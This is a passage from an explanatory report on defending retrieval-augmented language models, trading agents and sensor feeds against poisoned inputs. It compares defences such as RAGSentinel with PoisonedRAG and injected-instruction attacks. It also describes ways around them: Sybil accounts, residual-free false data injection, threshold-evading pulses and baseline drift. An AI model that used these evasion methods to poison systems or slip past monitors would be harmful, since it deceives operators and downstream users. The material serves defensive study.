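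In tests without an attack, ReliabilityRAG was only slightly less accurate than an undefended system. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, it answered 66.0% correctly, compared with 66.6% for the undefended system and 60.4% for RobustRAG's keyword version. When the top-ranked document contained injected instructions, ReliabilityRAG answered 59.6% correctly, the undefended system 31.2% and RobustRAG 57.6%. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false claims. The difference from RobustRAG is largest for short biographies, which a language model graded out of 100. Without an attack, ReliabilityRAG scored 80, the undefended system 81 and RobustRAG 61.

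For larger collections, the system draws 20 random pairs of documents, answers the question from each pair and looks for contradictions between the answers. It picks higher-ranked documents more often, giving each document 10% less weight than the one above it. Shen and colleagues report that this version still performed decently when an attacker controlled 40% of 50 documents. However, the attacker's documents were the 20 ranked lowest, which together have less than 4% of the total weight, while the top document alone has 10%. With Mistral-7B on questions about recent news, accuracy stayed at 72% when the attacker controlled the bottom document but fell to 54% when the attacker controlled the top one.

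### A median for documents

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of the median more directly. It feeds the question to a separate encoder, first alone and then with each document, and records how each document changes the encoder's activations. Because all the documents are about the same topic, they share part of this change, which RAGSentinel removes by subtracting the average. The remaining change represents each document as a point in a space with many dimensions.

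The *geometric median* of a set of points is the location with the smallest total distance to all of them:

c = argminₓ Σ ‖x − zᵢ‖

In one dimension the geometric median is the ordinary median, and it has the same breakdown point of 50%. RAGSentinel measures how far each document's direction differs from that of the geometric median and from those of the document's nearest neighbours. It discards the outliers and gives the model at most half of the retrieved documents. When Quan and colleagues replaced the geometric median with a mean, attacks succeeded more often, and this weakened the method more than any other change they tested.

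Their proof requires genuine documents to outnumber planted ones, to lie close together and to be clearly separate from the planted ones. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that not every false document will be separate, and an operator can't check the separation on a live question without already knowing which documents are false. The guarantee also weakens well before half the documents are planted. The proof sets a bound on how far c can be from the genuine documents, and one term in that bound is proportional to k/(k − 2k′), where k is the number of documents and k′ the number of planted ones. For ten documents, this factor is 1.25 with one planted, 2.5 with three and 5 with four.

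The table gives Quan and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B with ten documents. In the attack, one of the ten was a PoisonedRAG document.

| Question set and measure | No defence | RobustRAG | RAGSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, correct with no attack | 78% | 67% | 71% |
| Natural Questions, attack success rate | 38% | 6% | 3% |
| HotpotQA, correct with no attack | 76% | 55% | 61% |
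| HotpotQA, attack success rate | 51% | 23% | 6% |
| MS MARCO, correct with no attack | 86% | 79% | 72% |
| MS MARCO, attack success rate | 32% | 6% | 5% |

RobustRAG loses most on HotpotQA, where one document is often not enough to answer a question. RAGSentinel's losses were 7 to 15 percentage points with Llama, but at most 5 with Mistral-7B and at most 6 with Qwen-2.5-7B.

These losses apply to every question, while the gains apply only to questions that someone attacks. On HotpotQA, Llama with RAGSentinel answered 60% of questions correctly under attack, compared with 43% without a defence. The filter would increase the total number of correct answers only if attackers targeted at least 47% of questions. For Mistral on Natural Questions, the threshold is 17%. Few operators face attacks on that scale, so most would need such a filter only if a planted answer does more harm than an ordinary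 mistake, as a scammer's phone number clearly does.

When four or more of ten documents were planted, RAGSentinel gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one. Jiao and colleagues' GuardRAG relies on nearly the opposite assumption, deleting tight groups of documents and keeping lone ones. An operator who doesn't know how many documents the attacker controls can't tell which assumption is safer.

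Quan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the method but couldn't use the encoder. These attackers did only slightly better than ordinary ones. But the default encoder is public, so an attacker who guesses that the operator uses it could download it and practise. Quan and colleagues leave that case open.

### The attacker chooses the count

All these guarantees hold only if the number of false inputs does not exceed a set limit. Xiang and colleagues justify a low limit on the grounds that an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results of a trusted search engine. This is reasonable for a well-covered question, but accurate results were probably not in the majority for Germain's invented hot-dog championship.

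A system counts accounts, websites or devices, but the guarantee is only useful if these belong to different people. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) described this weakness in computer networks that rely on several machines instead of one for protection. A hostile machine that can present many identities can control a substantial part of the network, so the extra machines no longer protect it. Douceur argued that such an attack is always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under "extreme and unrealistic assumptions" about equal resources and coordination.

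These assumptions matter, for example, on a website that makes each new account solve a computing puzzle. Someone with 100 times the computing power of an ordinary user can open about 100 accounts in the time that user takes to open one. Even if everyone had equal computing power, an attacker could open many accounts by solving the puzzles one after another, unless the site made all its users solve them at the same moment.

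Certification is hard too. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each party gets only one certificate. In practice, someone has to check by hand or in person, which is expensive and slow for a large system. The authority must also find and cancel lost or stolen identities.

### Simulated cars on Waze

Waze, a navigation app, estimates traffic speeds from drivers' phones. For *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015), Wang, Wang and colleagues wrote programs that sent Waze the positions of cars that didn't exist. They tested the programs on empty roads in the early morning and stopped whenever a real user came near. With no real users on the road, one slow simulated car was enough to make Waze display a traffic jam.

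To find out what happens when real drivers disagree, they sent slow and fast simulated cars down the same road together and compared the speeds that Waze displayed. The results fitted this formula:

speed = (M × speed of the larger group + m × average speed of all cars) / (M + m)

M and m are the numbers of cars in the larger and smaller groups. The formula gives extra weight to the majority, much as a robust method should. Suppose real cars travel at 65 miles per hour on a highway and simulated ones report 10. With three real cars and two simulated ones, the formula gives 56, compared with a plain average of 43. With two real cars and three simulated ones, it gives 19, compared with a plain average of 32. Waze displayed congestion on such roads below 40, so replacing one real car with a simulated one would have made it show a jam on a clear road.

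Adding simulated cars took little effort. Wang and colleagues ran 1,000 of them on one server, using 2% of its processing power, and found that a simple script could register 1,000 accounts in a day. Waze had begun to require verification by text message, but an attacker could bypass this with an older version of the app's interface or with disposable phone numbers. Waze also relied on the number of user reports to correct errors. Two consecutive "not there" reports removed a false accident from the map, but a second simulated car could keep it there by thanking the first for the warning. These tests are about ten years old, and Waze may work differently now.

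Wang and colleagues proposed trusting phones based on their physical encounters with other phones. When two cars appear to be close, the server has one car's phone broadcast a random network name over Wi-Fi, and the other car's phone shows that it is nearby by reporting the name. In tests at about 65 miles per hour, this worked 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres.

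The server records these meetings as a network. Real cars meet many strangers, but a simulated car can meet only other simulated cars or a phone that the attacker owns. A thousand simulated cars would therefore form a cluster with few links to everyone else, and the server can find it by spreading trust outwards from a few known places, such as the Wi-Fi in a coffee shop. The attacker's reach then depends on how many real phones he has on the road rather than how many accounts he can register. Wang and colleagues evaluated the defence in simulations, not on Waze's users.

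This scheme is likely to disadvantage new drivers and people on quiet rural roads. They have met few other cars, so they look more like simulated drivers than city commuters do.

### Weights, limits and fees

Websites and social media accounts don't meet physically as vehicles on a highway do, so operators of text feeds need other ways to limit the influence of extra identities, such as giving established sources more weight. Suppose the 200 genuine posts from the sentiment example come from 150 established accounts with an average of +0.30 and 50 new ones with an average of −0.50, perhaps because a recent product is faulty. The overall average is still +0.10. If each new account counts for a tenth of an established one, the 50 planted posts, also from new accounts, lower the score only from +0.27 to +0.23. But the weighting had already raised the score by 0.17 before the attack began, a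 bigger error than the attack causes when the operator uses the median. The publisher list that Lu and Zhang tested is an extreme form of weighting, with a weight of zero for everyone not on it.

Attackers adapt to weighting by age or reputation by buying old accounts or publishing on an established site. Weighting sources by past accuracy has a similar weakness, because an attacker can build a good record by posting harmless true statements for months.

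A rate limit restricts how much each source can contribute. A limit of one post per account per day stops a single busy account from dominating the score and doesn't affect most honest users, but it doesn't stop an attacker from posting once from each of 50 accounts. A limit on a whole class of sources is stronger. If all new accounts together can supply at most 5% of the score, and established accounts average +0.10, new accounts can't push the score below 0.95 × 0.10 − 0.05, or +0.045. This is one of the few protections that work no matter how many posts the attacker plants. However, during an attack, honest newcomers have to share that 5% with all the false accounts.

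An entry requirement can be a fee, a deposit or an identity check. An attacker needs only one account to form a majority on a topic with no genuine posts, but more than 200 to outnumber 200 genuine posts. Those accounts would cost about $200 at $1 each, or about $4,000 at $20 each, which is still much less than the $21,000 that one trader made on the Paris thermometer. The attacker can also spread the cost by reusing the accounts. A customer who writes one review a year probably wouldn't pay $20, so a high fee may drive away honest sources faster than false ones, making a majority cheaper to buy.

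Class limits make sense where anyone can join and genuine posts are plentiful, as on a large social network. Identity checks are more practical for a small number of important sources, such as the companies that supply prices to a trading system. Weighting is easy to apply almost anywhere, but of the three measures it is the most likely to discount a new local news site that reports a story first.

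An operator who reduces the weight of new accounts can detect some of this harm by also calculating the score without the weights. In the example with the faulty product and no attacker, the two scores are +0.27 and +0.10. A gap that large is a good reason to read what the new accounts wrote before deciding whether they are running a campaign or making genuine complaints.

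## How can a system check a single report?

The invented resignation at ACME was one post by one person, so the system has no matching accounts to find and perhaps no other reports to average it with. A more capable model would solve only part of the problem, because false events mislead larger models too. The system can still check who issued the report, whether anyone else learned the same thing independently, and whether the report fits measurements that its author doesn't control.

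### What a signature proves

To sign a report digitally, a publisher needs a secret key and a matching public key. Its software computes a *hash* of the report, a short code that changes if any character changes, and uses the secret key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the text. A match proves that someone with the secret key signed the text and that nobody has altered it since.

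An encrypted web connection gives a crawler similar proof about the site it is reading, but the crawler can't pass that proof on. A company that buys copies of web pages therefore has to trust the vendor. A signature, however, stays with the item, and a vendor or news agency can sign every item in its feed.

The main standard for signing media files comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the group's *Content Credentials* specification, a camera or editing program writes statements about a file, such as how someone made or edited it, adds a hash of the file, and signs the package. A validator then checks only that the statements are "associated with the underlying asset, correctly formed, and free from tampering".

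This signature identifies the tool. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, recommends that publishers add a second signature, using a certificate in their own name. The certificate costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars a year. IPTC also keeps a list of publishers whose identity it has verified, but it makes no claims about the truth of what they publish (IPTC, *Media Provenance*).

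A signed report can therefore be false. CNBC and Reuters could both have put valid signatures on the tariff headline of April 2025, because both published it. Readers may still take credentials as a sign of quality. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026) found that people rated images with provenance labels as more credible and trusted the news source more. That extra trust would be misplaced if the story were wrong.

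A signature also doesn't prove that the publisher's own staff wrote the report. A hacker can take over a newsroom's account, as happened to the Associated Press in 2013, and if the newsroom's software automatically signs everything posted from the account, the hacker's posts get valid signatures too. If the signing key is on a separate system and an editor has to approve each use, the hacker can post but can't sign. A platform's "verified" badge doesn't offer this protection, because it appears beside every post from the account, including the hacker's.

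A genuine report can also mislead when it is old. In September 2008, a 2002 article about United Airlines' bankruptcy resurfaced online and investors took it for news. The airline's shares lost about three quarters of their value before the exchange halted trading. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* lists this "second bankruptcy" among false stories that spread across many sources. A digital signature made in 2002 would still have been valid in 2008. Recent versions of the C2PA standard require a secure timestamp, but it helps only if the system compares the signing date with the current date.

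Publishers also remove some of the recorded history on purpose. Credentials can reveal where and when someone took a photograph, which may endanger a source. Until tools for hiding such details improve, IPTC advises publishers to strip all earlier credentials before publication and sign only what they are willing to attest. The record then starts at the newsroom, so an operator can't trace the picture back to a camera.

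### How many publishers sign

The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* reports more than 6,000 members in its community, which promotes the C2PA standard. Few images on news sites carry C2PA credentials, however. On 1 November 2026, IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026), a monthly crawl, examined 7,350 images from news publishers in 122 countries and found credentials on about 40 of them (0.54%).

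The July crawl found content credentials on 15 of 6,845 images. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) lists OpenAI as the signer of six, IPTC itself of four, Adobe of three and the design company Canva of two. It lists no news publishers, but the crawl records only who issued the main certificate and could have missed a publisher's separate signature. A system that trusted every signed image would mostly have favoured pictures from AI and design tools, so a system has to check who signed an image as well as whether the signature is valid.

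Some broadcasters do sign their work. IPTC reports that France Télévisions has signed its midday and evening bulletins every day since September 2025. It also reports that at a meeting in Tokyo in October 2026, Ukraine's public broadcaster explained why it signs its journalism, and a Japanese broadcaster said it had used C2PA in production for a year. A crawl of photographs would largely miss these examples because they are videos or whole news operations. Live streams have been signed only in demonstrations.

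At these rates, a missing credential is almost no evidence that an image is false. If false images never had valid credentials and 0.54% of genuine ones did, learning that an image had none would raise the odds that it was false by a factor of 1/0.9946, or about half a percent. An operator who rejected every image without valid credentials would lose more than 99% of the genuine ones.

Credentials also get lost or broken before an image reaches the system. LinkedIn shows a mark on images that arrive with valid credentials, but strips the credentials from the copy it displays. One of the 15 images in the July crawl failed validation because the file had changed after signing, which usually happens when a site's delivery network recompresses images. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) reports that the share of news images with no embedded information is nine percentage points higher than in a 2019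 study. Publishers can add an invisible watermark that links to a stored copy of the credentials, but IPTC warns that all current watermarks produce both misses and false matches.

One way of signing text looks like an attack because it hides characters in the text. According to the software library *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, the latest C2PA standard defines three methods, one of which stores the signature in invisible characters that survive copying and pasting. Filtering out hidden text is a sensible defence against altered headlines, but it would also delete this signature. The operator therefore has to verify signatures before cleaning the text.

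### Ten outlets that copied one post

Corroboration can expose a false claim that a signature check would miss, because it brings in another observer. But ten outlets that copied the same post should count as one source. Sometimes the copying is easy to see, as when Reuters based its tariff report on CNBC's. But many websites copy without attribution, so a program has to infer the copying.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, infer copying from shared mistakes. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two careful websites working independently will often agree on the right answer but seldom make the same mistake.

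Let ε be the chance that an independent site gets a fact wrong, n the number of possible wrong answers, and c the share of a copying site's facts that it copies. Each fact that both sites report then multiplies the odds that one copied from the other:

- by (1 − ε + cε)/(1 − ε) if both give the right answer
- by (cn + ε − cε)/ε if both give the same wrong answer
- by 1 − c if they give different answers

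With ε = 20%, n = 10 and c = 80%, these factors are 1.2, about 40 and 0.2. Suppose two websites each report on the same ten facts about ACME, and the operator initially assigns a 20% probability that one copies from the other. If they give the same correct answers on eight facts and different answers on two, the probability of copying falls to about 4%. If they still agree on eight but two of those shared answers are wrong, it rises to about 98%.

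The operator can then give less weight to votes from sites that probably copied. Dong and colleagues count the first site in full and multiply each later site's vote by 1 − cP for every site already counted, where P is the probability of copying between the two sites and c is the probability that a copier copies any given value. If c is 0.8 and ten sites report the resignation, together they count as about 1.3 sites when every pair has a 98% probability of copying, and as between eight and nine when every pair has a 4% probability.

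This is circular, because finding shared mistakes requires knowing the right answers, which the vote is supposed to establish. Dong and colleagues therefore alternate between finding shared mistakes and estimating the right answers. In their example, five sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Only the first source is right about everyone, and the fourth and fifth copied from the third, with some errors. A plain majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong.

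In the first round, the method estimates an 87% probability of copying between the first two sources, because they share three answers. After the provisional vote marks those answers as correct, the probability drops to 18%, while it stays at 97% or more among the other three sources. The discounted vote gets four of the five employers right. When the method also gives more weight to sources that have been accurate elsewhere, it gets all five right.

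For breaking news, the operator has to do most of this work in advance. A new story offers only one fact to compare, so the evidence of copying must come from the sites' past reports, which a new site doesn't have. Checking for copying can also make the search for true answers 10 to 100 times slower, as Li, Dong and colleagues note in *Scaling up Copy Detection*. An operator could compute the probabilities of copying overnight and apply them when a story arrives.

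Honest sites sometimes share mistakes too, especially out-of-date facts. If ten sites still name ACME's previous finance chief, they may not have updated their pages. Dong and colleagues adjust for this by treating a common mistake as weaker evidence. In the extreme case where every site that errs makes the same mistake, the factor of 40 falls to about 4.

A single original source can still be a good one. If ACME announces its finance chief's resignation and 50 outlets rewrite the announcement, the 50 reports count as little more than one, but ACME is well placed to know whether its finance chief has resigned. The operator should use copy detection to find where a claim started, and then judge how reliable that source is.

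### What waiting costs

A system that waits for a second source will avoid some false reports, but it will also be late on every genuine scoop, because a scoop has only one source at first.

The value of waiting for a second report depends on how quickly a real event would produce one. Suppose 95% of real explosions at the White House would produce a second, independent report within two minutes, and invented ones never would. Two minutes without one would then cut the odds that the first report is true by a factor of 20. An executive's overnight resignation might have few witnesses, so perhaps only 10% of real ones would be independently confirmed that quickly. Two minutes without confirmation would then reduce the odds by only a tenth.

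The harm from delay also varies. Suppose acting at once on a true report saves a trader $1,000, acting ten minutes later saves $300, and acting on a false report loses $500. If ten minutes are enough to settle the question, acting at once is better only when 700p is greater than 500(1 − p), where p is the probability that the report is true. This means p must be above about 42%. Waiting for confirmation usually does less harm in a question-answering system, because the system can immediately answer that one unconfirmed post claims the finance chief has resigned.

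Waiting helps only if the system waits for a source with first-hand knowledge. The false tariff headline looked better supported as more outlets repeated it, but the White House's denial showed that it was false.

### Comparing a sensor with its neighbours

A system can check a report against measurements that don't depend on anyone's account of events. The simplest check compares a sensor's readings with those from others nearby, which helped make the spikes on the Paris thermometer suspicious.

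Suppose the temperature is 18°C at three nearby stations and someone heats one of them, so the readings are 18, 18 and 22. Their mean is 19.33, and the *residuals* (each reading minus the mean) are −1.33, −1.33 and +2.67.

To judge whether this is suspicious, the operator needs to know the sensors' ordinary errors. If these are typically 0.5 degrees, the operator divides each residual by 0.5, squares the results and adds them up, which gives 42.7. With three sensors and one unknown temperature, ordinary errors would push this total above 5.99 only 5% of the time, so the test raises an alarm. The test would usually miss a smaller change. If the readings were otherwise perfect, someone could raise one station's reading by about 1.5 degrees without crossing the threshold, which is enough to win a bet settled by that reading.

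Weather stations' readings can differ even when no one has tampered with them. A station beside a runway may always be warmer than one in a field, so the operator should subtract each station's usual difference before comparing readings. A rain shower can also reach one station 20 minutes before the next and cause a false alarm.

The test is also unreliable when the attacker tampers with more than one sensor. If he heats two of the three by 4 degrees, the readings are 22, 22 and 18, and the untouched sensor looks faulty. If he heats all three by 4 degrees, they all read 22 and the residuals are zero.

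### False readings that leave no residual

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, show that the last case is an example of a general weakness. Control centres estimate the condition of a power grid from many meters, using the model

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of m meter readings, and x is the list of n quantities that the operator wants to know. The table H has m rows and n columns and describes what each meter would read for any x, and e is the list of ordinary meter errors. In a power grid, x usually consists of the voltage angles at different points, and H depends on how the lines connect and on their electrical properties. For the three thermometers, x is a single temperature and H is a column of three ones.

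The operator finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings z and computes the residual z − Hx̂. If its length, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold τ, some readings are probably bad.

Now suppose an attacker adds a list of errors a to the readings, and that a = Hc for some list of numbers c. These are exactly the changes that the meters would show if the true state had moved by c. The best estimate therefore becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

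(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The attack doesn't change the residual, so readings that passed the test will still pass, however large c is. When someone heats all three thermometers, c is 4 and a is (4, 4, 4).

The attacker doesn't always need to change every sensor. Suppose three stations on a mountainside, at heights of 0, 500 and 1,000 metres, read 20, 17 and 14 degrees. The operator assumes that temperature changes steadily with height and estimates two unknowns, the temperature at the bottom and the rate of change. If the attacker leaves the bottom station alone but adds 2 degrees at the middle station and 4 at the top, the readings become 20, 19 and 18. They still lie on a straight line, so the residuals are still zero, but the estimated drop has gone from 6 degrees per kilometre to 2.

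Protecting selected sensors restores detection because a must be zero at every protected sensor. If the attacker can't change the bottom and top stations, the line has to pass through both true readings, and only one line does. Any change at the middle station then leaves a residual. In general, if the protected sensors alone determine all of x, c must also be zero, and no undetectable attack exists.

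Ruling out every undetectable attack on a system with m meters and n unknowns requires protecting at least n meters, because Liu, Ning and Reiter prove that an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find an undetectable change. One of their test cases is a standard model grid with 300 connection points, 1,122 meters and about 300 unknowns, so it would need about 300 well-chosen meters that nobody can tamper with. In most simulated cases, an attacker who compromised only ten meters could shift one chosen quantity by any amount.

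These were simulations, and a real attack would be difficult. The attacker has to know H, which changes as operators switch equipment in and out for maintenance, and many meters are inside guarded substations. The result is also exact only for a simplified, linear model of the grid, and becomes less accurate for large ones. Experienced staff might notice a state that passes the test but makes no sense.

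A program can make the same kind of judgement by comparing the estimate with earlier values. Three thermometers that all rise by 4 degrees in 12 minutes agree with each other, but air temperature seldom changes that fast. An attacker could get past this check by raising the readings slowly.

False text can pass a consistency check for a similar reason, as the false report of an arrest did with trading agents. To catch it, the operator has to add a source whose contents depend on whether the arrest happened, such as a court record.

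### News, web pages and sensor feeds

For news about a company, the best first check is usually provenance, because a signed announcement or regulatory filing comes from the company itself, which knows the facts. A leak has no such document, so the operator has to wait for corroboration from outlets that don't normally copy each other. Measurements help with events that leave physical traces, such as an explosion or a closed port.

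Few web pages are digitally signed, but a crawler records the address of each page it reads. The address is enough for a question such as an airline's phone number, where the airline's own site should outweigh any number of other pages. For most other questions, it is more useful to discount pages that repeat the same source. This is easier than with news, because the system rarely has to use a web page by a deadline. When only one site covers a topic, the system has nothing to compare it with and should attribute the claim to that site instead of stating it as fact.

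Residual tests suit sensor feeds if the operator protects enough of the sensors. Signatures are worth adding, but they cover only the path from the device to the operator. A thermometer that signs its readings will produce a valid signature for 22 degrees even if someone is holding a heater beside it. If that thermometer is the only one, a residual test can't help either, because with one reading and one unknown temperature, the estimate always equals the reading and the residual is always zero. The operator needs a second instrument to detect anything, and a third to tell which one is wrong.

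## When should an alarm sound, and what should follow?

Someone has to choose the level at which a residual, a similarity score or a probability of copying sets off an alarm. That level has to suit a feed in which attacks are rare, genuine news arrives in bursts, and a decision may be due within seconds.

### A hundred planted items in a million

Suppose a system reads a million items a day, of which 100 are planted. A detector that catches 95% of planted items and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones raises 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If a person needs two minutes to check each alarm, one day's alarms take 336 hours, a full day's work for 42 people. If the false-positive rate falls to 0.01%, the detector raises only about 100 false alarms. About half of all alarms are correct, and one person can check them all in six and a half hours.

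The calculation is easiest with odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (detection rate / false-positive rate)

The odds that an item is planted start at 1 to 9,999. An alarm from the first detector multiplies them by 95, to about 1 to 105, and an alarm from the second multiplies them by 9,500, to slightly less than even. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 100% would hardly change either result, so for a rare attack nearly all the improvement has to come from lowering the false-positive rate.

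Many published detectors have false-positive rates of several percent. If a system received a million questions a day, TRACE, a detector that looks for words that drive an answer, would raise about 130,000 false alarms daily at its balanced setting, far more than anyone could read.

The usual tests are also too small to show that a detector's false-positive rate is low enough. If a detector raises no false alarms on n genuine items, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/n. A test with no false alarms on 100 questions is therefore compatible with a rate of 3%. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, an operator would need about 30,000 genuine items without a false alarm.

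Running two checks in a row can reduce false alarms enough if their errors are unrelated. Two detectors that each catch 95% of planted items and wrongly flag 1% of genuine ones would together catch about 90% and wrongly flag 0.01%. But both may flag a burst of true reports about one event. If the second detector also flags 10% of the genuine items that the first wrongly flagged, a system receiving a million genuine items a day would still have about 1,000 false alarms a day.

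Checking items later, when the system is about to act on them, can take less work. Suppose only 1,000 of the million items would change an answer or an order. Attackers write items to be acted on, so suppose 20 of the planted ones are among those 1,000. The original detector, with its 1% false-positive rate, would raise 19 correct alarms and about 10 false ones. This does not protect a sentiment score, because every item changes the result a little.

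### Adding up small deviations

A campaign may shift a score without any single item looking odd. The standard tool for finding a small, lasting shift is the *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) chart, which dates from 1954. An operator first works out the score's normal mean μ and standard deviation σ, then converts each new reading x to z = (x − μ)/σ. After each reading, the chart updates a running total:

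Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k)

Subtracting the allowance k every time pulls the total back towards zero when there is only ordinary variation. An alarm sounds when the total exceeds a threshold h. A second total, with the sign of z reversed, detects falls. In the university lecture course *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) explains that k should be half the size of the shift the operator most wants to catch.

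*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, works through 15 readings whose mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh. A limit of three standard deviations from the old mean misses the change because no single reading exceeds it. A CUSUM chart with an allowance of k = 0.5 and an alarm threshold of h = 5 detects it on the fifth reading after the shift, as the running total climbs from 0.14 to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91.

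The table gives the chapter's figures for the average number of readings before an alarm. The first row shows how often each method raises a false alarm, and the other rows show how long each method takes to detect a real shift.

| Shift in the mean | Limit of 3σ on single readings | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 |
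| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM detects small shifts much faster and very large ones slightly more slowly, so both sources suggest running the two methods together. Neither is much help against a single false headline, because ten hourly readings take ten hours and a trading agent will have acted on the headline in the first minute.

One false alarm per 465 hourly readings sounds tolerable, but an operator who follows 1,000 companies would get about 52 a day. Raising h reduces them. Bourazas gives an approximation for the average number of readings between false alarms on a chart that watches one direction:

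(eᵇ − b − 1) / (2k²), where b = 2k(h + 1.166)

The average interval between false alarms grows exponentially with the alarm threshold h, while the delay in detecting a real shift grows roughly in proportion to h. Raising h from 5 to 9 reduces false alarms from 52 a day to about one, and increases the average delay in detecting a 1σ shift from 10 readings to 18.

These figures assume that readings are independent, but news readings aren't, because a story that lowers the score this hour usually lowers it next hour too. In Bourazas's example, a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive readings cuts the interval between false alarms from 200 readings to 38. A day of unusually mixed opinions can also shorten the interval. If the standard deviation doubles while the mean stays the same, the interval falls from 200 readings to about 15. The usual remedy for correlation is to forecast each reading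 from the previous ones and run CUSUM on the forecast errors. The operator can estimate the forecasting model from past periods that include big genuine stories.

Even a correct alarm shows only that the score has shifted. A real product recall would trigger an alarm just as a poisoning campaign would, so the next step is to check who posted and whether those accounts resemble each other more than a null model predicts.

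The chart also gives a rough starting time for the shift, which is the reading after the total was last zero. In the textbook example, the estimate is the second reading, although the shift began at the eighth. An operator who uses the estimate to choose which posts to review will sometimes include many harmless ones.

### Campaigns that stay below the threshold

If a campaign moves the mean by less than the allowance, k, the total tends to fall back to zero. With k = 0.5 and an average of 200 readings between false alarms, a shift of 0.25σ takes about 56 readings to cause an alarm. Alarms are then only 3.6 times as frequent as they would be by chance, so the operator has little reason to treat one as a sign of an attack. Tuning the chart for small shifts, with k = 0.1 and the same false-alarm rate, shortens the wait only to about 44 readings.

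The campaign has to stay small, though. The total rises by at least z − k at every reading, so if no alarm has sounded in T readings, the values of z add up to at most kT + h. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, they can average at most 0.55 over 100 readings. If a sentiment score normally varies by 0.05 from hour to hour, its average over those 100 hours can't be more than about 0.03 from the baseline. A shift that small is harmless for most purposes, but not if a trading program sells whenever the score drops below zero and the score is usually just above zero.

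*Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) describes an attacker who stays below the threshold by pushing for a while, waiting for the total to fall, and then pushing again. With k = 0.5, one push of 4σ adds about 3.5 to the total, and seven quiet readings remove it. The average shift is only 0.5σ, but the attacker can time each push for the minutes before a bet settles. An attacker can also avoid a lasting shift by alternating the direction of the pushes. In tests on simulated walking robots, *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) found that monitors based on prediction errors missed disturbances that swung evenly around zero. Text feeds may behave differently, but a trader could profit from swings in both directions.

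All this assumes that the baseline stays fixed. But most operators update it because what counts as normal changes, and an attacker can then move the baseline. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) tests this kind of poisoning on a network traffic detector and presents a defence. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) works out how much effort such an attack takes.

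Their detector represents each item as a point, takes the centre of the last n points as normal, and flags any point more than a distance r from that centre. The attacker keeps sending points just inside the boundary, always on the same side. The detector accepts each one and moves its centre by about r/n, so with n = 1,000, the attacker needs about 5,000 points to move the centre by 5r. If the detector averaged every point it had seen, each new point would matter less than the one before, and the same move would take about 147,000 points. But the detector would also adjust very slowly to genuine change.

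Those numbers assume that the attacker supplies every point. Genuine points pull the centre back, and if the attacker supplies a share ν of the total, the two effects balance once the centre has moved by rν/(1 − ν). That is about 0.05r for a share of 5% and 0.25r for 20%. Limiting how much new accounts can contribute therefore protects the baseline as well as the score. But the balance fails if the centre moves far enough for the detector to reject genuine points, because rejected points no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore also analyse a limit on the false-positive rate. An operator can apply this by freezing the baseline when the share of rejected items rises and keeping a copy from a period that someone has reviewed.

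### Responses short of deletion

Most alarms are false at realistic attack rates, so the first response should usually do little harm to genuine items. The system doesn't have to delete an item just because it triggered an alarm.

| Response | Cost if the item is genuine | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Lower its weight | The score is slower to reflect real news | Sentiment scores built from many items |
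| Hold it for corroboration | The system is late on a true scoop | Events that other sources would soon report |
| Limit the size of any action | A smaller gain from true news | Trading agents |
| Answer with a warning | Readers doubt something true | Question-answering |
| Hand over to a person | Staff time and delay | Rare decisions with large consequences |
| Remove it and recompute | The system loses true evidence | Items that someone has confirmed as planted |

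A response is worthwhile if p > C/(B + C), where p is the probability that the item is planted, B is the harm the response prevents if the item is planted, and C is the harm it does if the item is genuine. Suppose a warning prevents $300 of harm if the item is planted and does $2 of harm if it is genuine. The warning is worthwhile whenever p exceeds 0.7%, so even the detector with 10,000 false alarms a day is good enough to trigger it. If deletion prevents $1,000 of harm when the item is planted and does $1,000 of harm when it is genuine, p must exceed 50% for deletion to be worthwhile and 59% for it to be better than the warning. Neither detector from the start of this section reaches that level without a further check.

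Warnings work only if the reader heeds them. That reader may be a model, and some models in Wang and Saxena's tests ignored the warnings.

A limit on the size of actions works without any detector. If the operator allowed at most $2,000 on news from a single source, instead of the roughly $16,000 that Wang and Saxena's agent committed, an attacker would need eight times as many agents to produce the same volume of orders. The operator would give up most of the profit on genuine scoops, but that may be worthwhile for a system that can't verify them.

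Handing decisions to a person is harder to scale. Someone who spends two minutes on each alarm can check 240 in an eight-hour day, so the operator has to rank alarms by probable harm and decide in advance what the system does with the rest. Waiting is also a decision, because an agent that keeps a large position in ACME stands to lose money if the resignation is real.

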